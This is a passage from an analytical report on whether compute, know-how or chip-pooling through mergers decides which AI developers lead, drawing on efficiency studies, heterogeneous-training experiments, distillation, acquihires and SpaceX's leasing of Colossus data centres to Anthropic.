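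Product cycles are also far shorter in AI. Haucap and colleagues followed drug companies for four years after a merger, which is longer than the time since GPT-4 came out. If two merging companies need a year to combine their teams and software, that is a small part of the decade or so it takes to develop a new medicine, but long enough for METR's time horizon for AI to double almost three times at its recent pace.

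## Statistical studies of whether compute or know-how sets developers apart

If the leading developers are ahead mainly because they have more compute, acquiring a failed rival's chips should help them a lot. If they are ahead because of what their researchers know, it matters more which developer gets the chips. Researchers can investigate this by comparing published models, which differ in training compute, release date and developer.

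### The "secret sauce" study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and worked out training compute from each model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. For 16 models they had to rely on an outsider's estimates, because the developers hadn't published the figures. They then fitted the equation

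ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + *b* × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder,

where *y* is the model's score, corrected for guessing. The left-hand side is called the log-odds, and it allows for the fact that scores flatten out as they approach 100%. The period effect captures improvements in method that reached all developers. The developer effect is the "secret sauce": anything that makes one company's models consistently better than their compute would predict, such as good data, skilled engineering or a larger model to learn from.

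Compute explained 32% of the variation in performance across all the models, and 45% among those from ten major developers. Depending on which models the researchers included, the developer effect explained 14% to 34% and shared progress 3% to 10%. The rest, between a third and a half, came from differences between individual models.

Ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, so the other effects can be expressed as equivalent increases in compute. Progress shared across developers had the same effect over the whole period as 7.5 times the compute. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic were too imprecise to show whether either used compute more efficiently than small developers.

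The table shows the sources of two kinds of improvement, measured in log-odds. The first is from the best model early in the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, to the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The second is from the first model to score 15%, Google's Flan UL2, to the major developers' most economical model at that level, Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

| Source of the change | Best model | Cheapest model scoring at least 15% |
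|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, enough to account for its whole improvement over that model. Below the frontier, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, and shared progress and developers' own know-how ("secret sauce") contributed about equally to the fall. Some of that reduction depends on large models, though. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by shrinking a bigger model it had already trained, and the study's figure appears to cover only the compute for the shrinking.

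The 80–90% figure describes progress over almost two years, not the gap between rivals at one moment, so it is easy to misapply to mergers. At the end of 2025, the largest of the five leading developers had less than three times as much compute as the smallest. The study estimates that even pooling all five developers' compute, a 3.5-fold increase, would raise a score of 80% only to about 86%. Among the major developers' models, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. So compute can drive most of the progress at the frontier without deciding which of several well-equipped developers is ahead. For example, xAI's Grok 4 scored slightly lower than GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), though Epoch AI speculatively estimates that it used over seven times as much training compute.

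The study may also overstate the role of compute. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.47 instead of 0.79. At that rate, compute would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5 points between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, rather than all of them. The lower figure comes from just 61 models, and errors in the compute estimates could have pushed it down. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which account for much of the progress since. When the researchers added the ten they had excluded, progress at the frontier depended less on compute.

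### Methods that work better at large scale

The "secret sauce" equation treats compute and better methods as separate contributions, but some methods only help when developers use a lot of compute. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where this gain came from.

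They first removed improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, and others taken from the literature brought the total to less than 100. They then trained models of several sizes using the Transformer, the design behind almost all language models today, and the LSTM, an earlier design. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one.

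Extrapolated to the compute that a typical notable model of 2023 used, the switch to Transformers was worth a factor of 352. A second change, known as Chinchilla scaling, was worth 3.7. It consisted of training on more text instead of putting so much of the compute into making models larger. Everything else was worth 2.6, so the total is

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

The first two changes account for 88% of this, counted in doublings, and both are worth more at larger scale.

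This favours concentration because the developer with the most compute gains the most from such a method. It may also be the only one to notice the method, since a small developer could test the same idea, see little benefit and drop it. By Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew 63% a year while compute grew 4.1-fold. If a new method behaved the same way, a developer with 3.5 times the compute would get about half as much again out of it:

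3.5^(ln 1.63 / ln 4.1) ≈ 1.5.

But a merged developer would first have to find such a method, because its rivals already use Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that the same series of models can show rapid progress when measured against an LSTM and none when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights, which is tiny by today's standards. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls extrapolating across five orders of magnitude heroic, and suggests that better training data explains much of the gain. Mertens and colleagues tested whether extra compute became more valuable over time, as it should if new methods favour large models, and found no statistically significant change. But their data begin after developers had adopted Transformers and learned about Chinchilla scaling, the two changes that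 mattered most, so the test couldn't have detected the effect of either.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the data explanation by training small models on every combination of methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data was worth a factor of 12 and better methods a factor of 3.7. Every method and text collection they used was public, so any developer could have had these gains without buying a rival. However, Patel and Han think the main value of work on methods was to make very large training runs possible, for instance by keeping them stable, and small experiments can't measure that benefit.

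### How much compute past inventions needed

Discovering a method may take far less compute than exploiting it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, to learn whether legal limits on compute would slow research. For each innovation, Barnett estimated from the original paper how much compute the experiments had used and how powerful the hardware was.

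About half of the innovations needed no more hardware than eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. The Transformer came out of experiments on a single machine with eight chips much slower than an H100. So researchers with little hardware discovered the method that Gundlach and colleagues found to benefit most from scale, and could already tell it was better.

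This weakens the case for concentration because it suggests that developers don't have to merge to make important discoveries. The compute used in experiments has grown about 2.5-fold a year, but Barnett projects that the median innovation in 2028 would still need only about 1,000 H100s. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers, had about 600 times that at the end of 2025.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, which papers rarely report, and the much larger tests developers may need before they trust a method in an expensive training run. He also couldn't include the private research of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The missing experiments could account for a lot of compute, since most R&D compute goes to exploration. A plausible reading of both studies is that many developers can come up with a good method but only a few can confirm that it works at the largest scale.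 The large developers can test the small ones' methods without owning them, as long as the small ones publish.

### Competing with a tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay considers whether developers that far behind could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' outputs. Any of these would narrow the gap only if it helped the smaller developer more than the larger one.

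Epoch AI doubts that DeepSeek is more inventive than larger developers. DeepSeek has produced some notable methods, but larger developers can run more experiments and hire more of the best researchers. Junior researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. OpenAI and Google also produced many of the biggest advances, including the first reasoning models.

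Developers can copy each other's advances quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first such model. DeepSeek's R1 took perhaps a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess. But the leaders can copy too, especially from developers that publish their work. A follower also needs about three months for a new training run, during which the leader keeps improving. And MiniMax and Z.ai spend heavily on experiments, which they wouldn't do if copying could replace research.

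Training on a rival's outputs, known as distillation, looked the most promising. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. One with 32 billion weights scored 62% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, compared with 72% for R1 itself. Epoch AI estimates that reaching such GPQA scores without distillation would have taken several times as much pretraining compute, and that the savings were far larger on a mathematics test. The savings are probably smaller across a wide range of tasks, and there are limits to what very small models can learn this way. One with 1.5 billion weights scored only 34% on GPQA. Distillation takes relatively little data, though. About 4 billion text fragments are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

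Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation narrows the compute gap several-fold, but that all three approaches together probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage at the frontier. Followers can still get close, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did in December 2025, when it scored 146.5 on the ECI with about a sixteenth of GPT-5's estimated training compute. GPT-5 had scored 150 four months earlier. This comparison excludes the compute each company used for research and anything DeepSeek may have learned from other developers' models.

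Followers also benefit from progress that the whole field shares. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that if leaders kept more of their methods secret, followers would catch up more slowly but would still close in on them in the long run unless shared progress stopped completely.

### Whether scarcity leads to better methods

Some people argue that developers with little compute help everyone by finding more efficient methods. The usual example is DeepSeek, which couldn't freely buy Nvidia's best chips because of US export controls. Mynavi News' *中国AIは本当にOpenAIに追いついたのか？* (2026) describes how DeepSeek saved compute when training V3. The model has a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text. DeepSeek also used less precise arithmetic and reduced the traffic between chips. The main training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost about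 $5.6 million at $2 an hour, not counting research. DeepSeek published its methods, and other developers adopted some of them. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has a very similar design.

An unproven method that fails wastes less compute in a small training run than in a huge one, so developers with less compute may be more willing to try one. Barnett expects that researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments, abandon failures sooner and look for methods that suit small models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more and more compute, which would explain Gundlach and colleagues' result. If so, an industry of a few very large developers might concentrate on methods that nobody else could use.

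DeepSeek's record only partly supports the scarcity argument. Google researchers, who had plenty of compute, were using mixture-of-experts designs in language models years before DeepSeek did. Of the 17 innovations Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed only five, and he thinks even that share is too high because companies tend to cite their own work. Scarcity may have led DeepSeek to combine and refine existing ideas more than to invent new ones.

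Losing an inventive follower could slow progress at the frontier more than giving its chips to a leader would speed it up. A leader that took over a developer with a tenth of its compute would gain only 10% more compute, while a published method that halved the compute needed for training would double the leader's effective compute. The loss would be temporary if someone else soon found the same method, but nobody has measured how often that happens.

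### The gap in late 2026

Estimates of how far followers trail the leaders vary. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months on the ECI in the first five months of 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had earlier found gaps of four and five months on its own cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025.

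Rankings have been just as changeable. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that a DeepSeek model released in September scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's. But in late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Anthropic had released a stronger model in the meantime, and Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in a way that hurt the Chinese models slightly. LiveBench and the Artificial Analysis index are also too different for their scores to show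 how much the gap widened.

New restrictions have made it clearer what followers depend on. In September Anthropic said it had detected nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been working to block distillation. On 19 November the US government began requiring licences for foreign data centres that provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips.

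A source quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* said Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of the safeguards against distillation. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. It has denied that distillation was behind Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's design. Z.ai also credits design, saying its GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights, matches models with two to three trillion.

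SBS's *미국 칩 규제 강화, 중국 AI모델 개발에 직격탄*, a Korean news report, cites an estimate from inside DeepSeek that the company's lag behind the best American model would grow from between three and six months to nine months if distillation became impossible. By that estimate, distillation saves DeepSeek three to six months. In the growth model, Anthropic would gain about three and a half months from taking over SpaceXAI's compute. The DeepSeek figure is one anonymous source's account of a forecast, but it suggests that access to a leader's outputs can help a follower as much as a large takeover helps a leader.

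Even without a government rule, a merged developer could put followers in a similar position by outbidding them for rented chips and restricting access to its models. But followers could still train on another leading developer's outputs as long as that developer sold access on easier terms.

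## Engineering evidence: can one developer use another's chips?

The growth models assumed that a developer could add a rival's chips to its own and use them all equally well. In practice, two companies' chips often differ in speed and memory, need different software and sit hundreds of miles apart. How much this matters depends on whether the combined developer uses the chips for one very large training run or many smaller jobs.

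### Why the slowest chips hold back a training run

The simplest way to divide up a training run is data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of text. The groups then average their proposed changes to the weights, and every copy makes the same change. No group can start the next step until the slowest one has finished.

The largest models don't fit on one chip, so developers also split the model itself. In pipeline parallelism, each chip handles a few consecutive layers of the model and passes its results on. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic within each layer, which takes far more communication. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two exchanges of data per layer to run text through the model. A model with 96 layers therefore needs 192 exchanges before the chips start working out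 how to change the weights.

Suppose a developer with 1,000 GB200s takes over 1,000 H100s from a failed rival. A GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the takeover raises the developer's total computing power by 40%. Suppose also that each training step takes as much work as one H100 does in 35,000 seconds, and that the chips need one second to exchange results within one site or six seconds between two distant sites. The step times are then as follows.

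| Arrangement | Calculation | Exchange | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200s alone | 14 s | 1 s | 15 s |
| All chips, equal shares of the work | 17.5 s | 1 s | 18.5 s |
| All chips, shares matched to their speed | 10 s | 1 s | 11 s |
| Matched shares, H100s at a distant site | 10 s | 6 s | 16 s |

If the GB200s and H100s get equal shares of the work, the GB200s finish in seven seconds and then sit idle for more than ten, so the run is slower than it would be without the H100s. Dividing the work in proportion to the chips' speeds makes the run 36% faster than using the GB200s alone. But if the H100s are far away and exchanging data with them takes more than five seconds, the developer would do better to leave them out.

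Limited memory makes the work harder to rebalance. If a developer gives its faster chips more layers, those chips also need more memory. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ETH* that chips' computing power has grown about 16-fold in five years, while their memory has grown less than fivefold. Work also has to be moved a whole layer at a time, so if each chip has five layers, moving one changes a chip's workload by 20%.

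A chip's peak speed can also be misleading if the chip has too little memory. Tang and colleagues tested four types of chip. One had a peak speed at least one and a half times that of an Nvidia A100, while another had a lower peak speed than an A100. Yet the slower type, which had twice the memory, trained a model with 100 billion weights 44% faster than the other. An estimate in H100e would rank the two types in the wrong order for that job.

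Software is a further obstacle. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips each have their own programming tools and communication software, so engineers have to adapt a training program before it runs well on another family of chips. Chips from different makers may also add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. When Tang and colleagues trained the same model on each of their four chip types, its prediction error differed by an average of 0.4% to 1.2% from its error on an A100. They considered this acceptable, but they first had to build tools to find and correct larger discrepancies.

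### Measured losses from mixing chips

Developers lose some computing power even without a merger. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) examined training jobs at ByteDance and found that slow parts affected 42.5% of the jobs and wasted 10.4% of all chip-hours. In the jobs that ran at less than a third of their proper speed, fewer than 3% of the workers caused the slowdown, probably because their servers were faulty or badly configured.

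Yu and colleagues measured the additional problem of mixing generations of Huawei's Ascend chips. When earlier software balanced the work by dividing up the model's layers, the slowest chips took up to 1.92 times as long as the fastest, leaving up to 32% of the computing power idle. The imbalance was worse for larger models. Yu and colleagues instead gave each group of chips a different amount of text, which made training up to twice as fast as with other software for mixed chips. They did not compare their system with what the chips could do separately.

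Tang and colleagues did make that comparison, using 1,024 chips of four types. Training one model on all of them was 77% as fast as the four types' separate speeds added together. When the researchers processed four times as much text per step, this rose to 104%. The figure can exceed 100% because chips with plenty of memory take the parts of the model that need it, which frees the others from workarounds that slow them down. However, processing more text per step means updating the weights fewer times for the same amount of text, so a developer who keeps increasing it will eventually waste compute.

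In a smaller test, *HetCCL* (2026) reports that adding two servers from another maker to two Nvidia servers sped up training by 56%. The other maker's servers were almost as fast as Nvidia's, so the four together reached about 80% of the sum of their separate speeds. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) reports a loss of only 1–2%, but the test used just one server from each company, with chips of nearly equal speed. Hu, Jia and colleagues, who ran it, warn that a badly divided model can train more slowly than it would on the slower server alone.

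Losses of this size would reduce the benefit of a merger without eliminating it. In the growth model, pooling the compute of all five leading developers put the largest about eleven months ahead. If it got only 80% of the normal output from the other four's chips, the gain would fall to about nine and a half months, or to seven months at 50%. These figures apply the loss to all the acquired compute, which is too pessimistic if much of it goes to jobs that don't need to combine different chips.

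The experiments are also far smaller than a frontier training run. Tang and colleagues also tested the largest mixed cluster in these comparisons, which had about 2,400 chips. The leading developers have the equivalent of hundreds of thousands or more. Larger clusters have more slow parts that hold up the rest, though large developers also have more engineers to fix them.

### Training across distant sites

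In ordinary data parallelism, chips exchange results after every training step, which is hard over long distances. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) found in simulations that delays over tens to hundreds of kilometres of fibre can significantly increase the share of time chips are idle. An alternative called DiLoCo lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before merging the copies. This greatly reduces communication, but the copies drift apart between merges.

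*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues, 2026) reports using this method to train a small language model on up to three supercomputers, one in the United States and two in Europe. One had Nvidia H100s and the others had older AMD chips. When the Dutch and Finnish machines did equal shares of the work, the faster Dutch one was idle for 75% of each training phase. Giving it five times as much work per step cut this to 8%.

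Even so, the main two-site run processed 55,000 text fragments a second, compared with 192,000 on the Dutch machine alone. It also produced a worse model, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 37.5 instead of 28.2. Palanciyan and colleagues conclude that the method is useful for academics who can't get enough time on any one machine, but not for beating a single site. A developer that already had a large cluster would have gained nothing from this arrangement.

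Google's results are much better. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Douillard, Rush and colleagues let each group of chips keep training while results are sent in the background. They tested this on two generations of TPU. The slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest without intervention, and the researchers added some artificial variation. The chips did useful work 84% of the time when every group had to wait for the others and 100% of the time when none had to, and the finished model was about as good. But when the system merged results as soon as any one group was ready, instead of briefly waiting for more, the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.0 to 25.7.

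The same researchers simulated borrowing spare chips at distant sites. Doubling the chips for half of the work cut training time by a quarter, the maximum possible. With ordinary data parallelism, the same extra chips made training 2% slower, because adding them and exchanging results over long distances took time.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, using links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional methods. In a simulation of eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits a second instead of 198.

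Google probably succeeded largely because it designed the chips, software and network together. A company that had just acquired a rival's data centres would start without that advantage. Google's models were also small by frontier standards, but its researchers found that their method improved relative to ordinary training as models grew. If that trend continues, distance will become less of an obstacle to pooling chips.

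### Work that doesn't need matching chips

Inference is the easiest use for a mixed collection of chips. Each request needs only one server or a small group of servers, so a developer can send some customers' requests to old chips and others to new ones. The old chips may be slower, but they don't slow down the rest. Even splitting a single request between two makers' chips can work. In a *HetCCL* test, one chip processed the user's text and the other generated the answer. The pair produced 33% less output than two Nvidia chips, but *HetCCL* attributes this to the other maker's slower chip, not to communication between the chips.

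Small experiments are nearly as flexible, because each can run on one type of chip at one site. Comparing results from different chips takes some care, since what looks like a small improvement could be caused by differences in rounding. Separate clusters are also suitable for generating synthetic data and having a model attempt practice problems, because both are mainly inference.

Final training runs accounted for only about 10–23% of R&D compute spending at the three developers that Denain and Wu studied, so the limits on very large runs are less serious for a merger than they appear. A merged developer could keep its best uniform cluster for the final run and move experiments and customer workloads to the acquired chips. It would need to combine different chips in one run only if that run were too large for its best cluster.

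The swap would help less with experiments close to the size of a frontier model, which also need a large, well-connected cluster. Older chips are much worse at serving AI agents than their peak speed suggests, so a developer might need many of them to serve its customers.

### Why SpaceX struggled with Colossus 1

SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis is the best-known example of these problems. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, it has computing power equivalent to about 276,000 Nvidia H100s, from a mix of H100, H200 and newer B200 chips. Bloomberg's Ludlow reported in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (June 2026) that the company had planned to train its most advanced models on three campuses at once. People familiar with the matter told him that connecting Colossus 1 to the other two campuses, more than 10 miles away, caused delays, and that ageing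 network equipment made the delays worse. The other campuses used mostly Blackwell chips, so faster chips would also have had to wait for the slower ones at Colossus 1.

Light crosses ten miles of fibre in less than a tenth of a millisecond, so distance alone probably didn't cause much delay unless the sites exchanged data many times in each training step. The links' capacity and the equipment at each end seem more likely to have been the main problem. If so, SpaceX could have fixed it with enough money and time, but decided that renting out the site was worth more.

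Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, gave a simpler explanation. He wrote that he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 because training had already moved to Colossus 2 (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). Both accounts could be true, since the faults would have been a good reason to move. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, goes further than Bloomberg and concludes that SpaceX couldn't make the site work for its own models. Ludlow's sources described trouble using it for SpaceX's models, especially in combination with other sites, but that doesn't mean nobody could train a model there.

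SpaceX's software may also have been at fault. Bug.hr's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, a Croatian news report, cites The Information's finding that Colossus achieved about 11% of its chips' peak speed, compared with about 40% at rival developers. At 40%, the same chips would do 3.6 times as much useful calculation. The 11% figure is second-hand and doesn't separate the effects of the network, the mixed chips and the software. But to the extent that software was the cause, a more skilled developer could get more out of Colossus 1 without replacing any hardware.

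Anthropic, which now rents the site, also has less need to connect it to other data centres. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic wanted chips for inference, which doesn't require the tight synchronisation that training does. The site added compute equal to about 23% of what Anthropic was estimated to have at the end of 2025, and it was already running when chips were scarce. A data centre that is a poor addition to one developer's largest training run can therefore be very useful to another, which can lease it without a merger.

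### The costs and benefits of using several kinds of chip

Anthropic already used several kinds of chips before it rented Colossus 1. It runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. According to Epoch AI, in April 2026 it signed large expansion deals with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, as a supplier.

Each additional chip family requires more engineering. *HetCCL*'s communication software alone took more than 30,000 lines of code, and Hu and colleagues had to fix frequent hangs before their AMD and Nvidia servers would train together reliably. Anthropic can avoid the hardest part of this work by keeping each training run on one family. It still has to make its models run efficiently on every family it uses to serve customers, and to repeat some of that work when a new model or chip comes out.

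This cost grows much more slowly than the number of chips, so a large developer can justify it more easily. If having several suppliers reduced Anthropic's quarterly compute bill of nearly $10 billion by 5%, it would save about $500 million a quarter, enough to pay 1,000 engineers $2 million a year each. The same 5% would save a small developer that spends $200 million a year on compute only $10 million a year, and it might do better to use one chip family well.

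The saving depends on whether Anthropic can credibly threaten to switch suppliers. That threat is weaker during a shortage, when a supplier can often find another buyer, and under multi-year contracts, which make switching harder. Protection against shortages may be worth more than a lower price. If Nvidia's newest chips arrive late or are sold out, Anthropic can expand with TPUs or Trainium, while a developer whose software runs only on Nvidia chips has to wait or outbid other buyers.

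However, the three chip designers Anthropic buys from all rely heavily on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and on the same few makers of high-speed memory, so a problem at one of these suppliers could affect all three chip families at once. Using more families gives Anthropic access to a larger share of the chips these suppliers can produce, but it increases the world's total only if the added demand leads them to build more capacity.

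Experience with several chip families also affects who could use a failed developer's chips. If Google closed DeepMind and rented out its TPUs, Anthropic could start using them quickly, while a developer that had only used Nvidia chips would first have to adapt its software. The first company able to use a large block of less common chips might therefore get them cheaply, even if another developer had better ideas for using them. Nvidia chips would be easier to pass on because almost every developer already uses them.

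## Cases of AI developers that merged, closed or became landlords

Since 2024, several AI developers have merged, closed or sold off their parts separately. At first the buyers already had plenty of chips, so they wanted researchers. By 2026 chips were scarce, and in the year's best-known deal a developer rented a whole data centre to a competitor and kept its own lab.

### The acquihires of 2024 and 2025

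In March 2024, in the first large acquihire, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, had raised $1.3 billion the year before and was assembling a cluster of about 22,000 H100s. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to Inflection's models. The remaining company kept Pi running but turned to adapting AI for businesses.

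Three months later Amazon did much the same with Adept, a start-up whose AI agents operated office software. Adept said it would have had to spend much of its time raising money to keep building its own models. Amazon licensed Adept's technology and hired its chief executive, David Luan, and part of his team. Luan then ran a new Amazon lab in San Francisco that researched artificial general intelligence.

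Amazon closed that 80-person site in July 2026, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Amazon Is Gutting Its AI Division After Sustained Failure*. Amazon now gives most of its Nova models only the resources they need to keep running, and has moved staff and compute to a single frontier project. Pieter Abbeel, who leads that project, also came to Amazon through an acquihire, when the company hired the founders of his robotics start-up in 2024.

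Character.AI lets users chat with invented characters. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and rehire its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, according to Forristal's *The AI graveyard*. Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Google's Gemini models. Character.AI kept its users, still had to pay to serve them, and said it would rely more on other companies' models. By autumn 2026 it had about 12 million active users and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. It also faced lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had encouraged children to harm themselves.

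Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and said it expected to find a buyer by late November or early December. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. That is less than 1% of what Google had paid, although Google's price included hiring the founders, and lawsuits had since hurt the company. Staff again left before the sale, as Disney hired several of Character.AI's engineers and made its former chief executive Disney's technology chief.

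AI Central's *Staying the Course* recounts how OpenAI's planned $3 billion purchase of Windsurf, which made a coding assistant, fell apart in July 2025. Google then paid a reported $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired Windsurf's chief executive, a co-founder and several leading researchers for Google DeepMind. Within days another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company, including the product, its customers and most of the staff.

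Microsoft, Amazon and Google did not make these deals to get chips, since they all owned far more than the start-ups could have offered them. Once the start-ups stopped trying to train leading models, they had less use for large clusters, and cloud companies could rent that capacity to someone else.

The acquihires have had little visible effect on the frontier. No model from Microsoft or Amazon has been the world's best since early 2024, even though each company had enormous numbers of chips and had just hired an experienced team. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI partly explains its result, because it limited how large a model Microsoft could train until late 2025. Amazon had no such limit. Google's models have led, but Google was already a frontier developer before it rehired Shazeer. Four deals are too few to show what acquihires usually achieve, but Amazon's experience suggests that a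 developer can have chips and researchers and still fall behind.

American authorities have generally not treated these deals as mergers, because the buyer never acquires the company. *How AI talent deals are testing Clayton Act Section 7*, in the National Law Review, describes David T. Wong's argument in the Yale Law Journal that they could. Section 7 forbids a company to acquire assets if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially, and Wong argues that a research team is an asset. Supporters of the deals reply that they bring start-ups money and computing resources, and that a non-exclusive licence leaves the start-up free to carry on. Critics answer that a start-up without its founders and main researchers is a much weaker competitor, and Character.AI's later history partly supports this. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has reportedly indicated that the agency is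 examining whether companies chose this structure to avoid review, but American courts haven't settled whether Section 7 covers these deals. Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team did count as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was too weak a competitor for the deal to affect competition much. A concentration index based on compute would miss such deals, because they transfer researchers rather than chips.

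### How xAI became a landlord

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. Elon Musk controlled both companies, and SpaceX had no AI lab of its own, so the number of developers stayed the same. All of xAI's chips, models, customers and staff passed to SpaceX.

xAI needed a richer parent. It had raised $20 billion in January at a valuation of $230 billion, according to Israel National News' *Musk merges SpaceX and xAI, signalling massive AI expansion*. But SpaceX's AI business, which includes xAI's results from before the merger, had an operating loss of about $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*.

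xAI also had more chips than it was using. Its Colossus data centre in Memphis reportedly ran at less than half its capacity during 2025. Demand for its chatbot, Grok, was weak. Bug.hr reports that downloads fell from more than 20 million in January 2026 to about 8.3 million in April, although a controversy over sexualised images had inflated the January figure. Daily users fell less, from 13.9 million to 12.2 million.

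Anthropic had the opposite problem and was limiting how much its paying customers could use its models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, when the company had planned for tenfold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*.

On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of capacity. Later that month it added part of Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer site. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, puts the total at about 325,000 chips for $1.25 billion a month. Roughly 100,000 of the rented chips are therefore at Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5. The technical faults that made Colossus 1 awkward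 for SpaceX can't explain why it also rented out chips at Colossus 2.

Under the contract, Anthropic keeps the rights to its models and data. Unlike a takeover, the deal therefore gave Anthropic the use of the chips without giving either company the other's researchers or methods.

SpaceX soon found other tenants. In June it agreed to rent about 110,000 chips to Google, which called them bridge capacity to meet demand for its business AI service, according to The Next Web. That month it also signed Reflection AI, a two-year-old start-up that develops open models. Reflection is renting Nvidia's GB300 chips at Colossus 2, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026).

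### Why the reported sums differ

News reports have valued Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX at $40 billion to $120 billion. The figures differ mostly because Anthropic later rented much more computing power.

| Contract | Period | Monthly fee | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
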